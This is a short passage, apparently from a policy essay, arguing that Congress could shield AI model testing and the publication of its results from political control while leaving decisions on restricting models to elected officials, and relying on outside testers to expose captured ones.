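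Congress could also insulate only the testing, the records and the publication of results from political control, and leave elected officials to decide whether to restrict a model. A wrong test result does limited harm if others can repeat the test, but a wrong order can keep a useful product off the market for years. A president could still ignore a finding that a model was dangerous, but the public would know about the finding. If companies had captured the protected testers, results from Britain, a state or a nonprofit would eventually contradict theirs, as long as those bodies still had access to the models.
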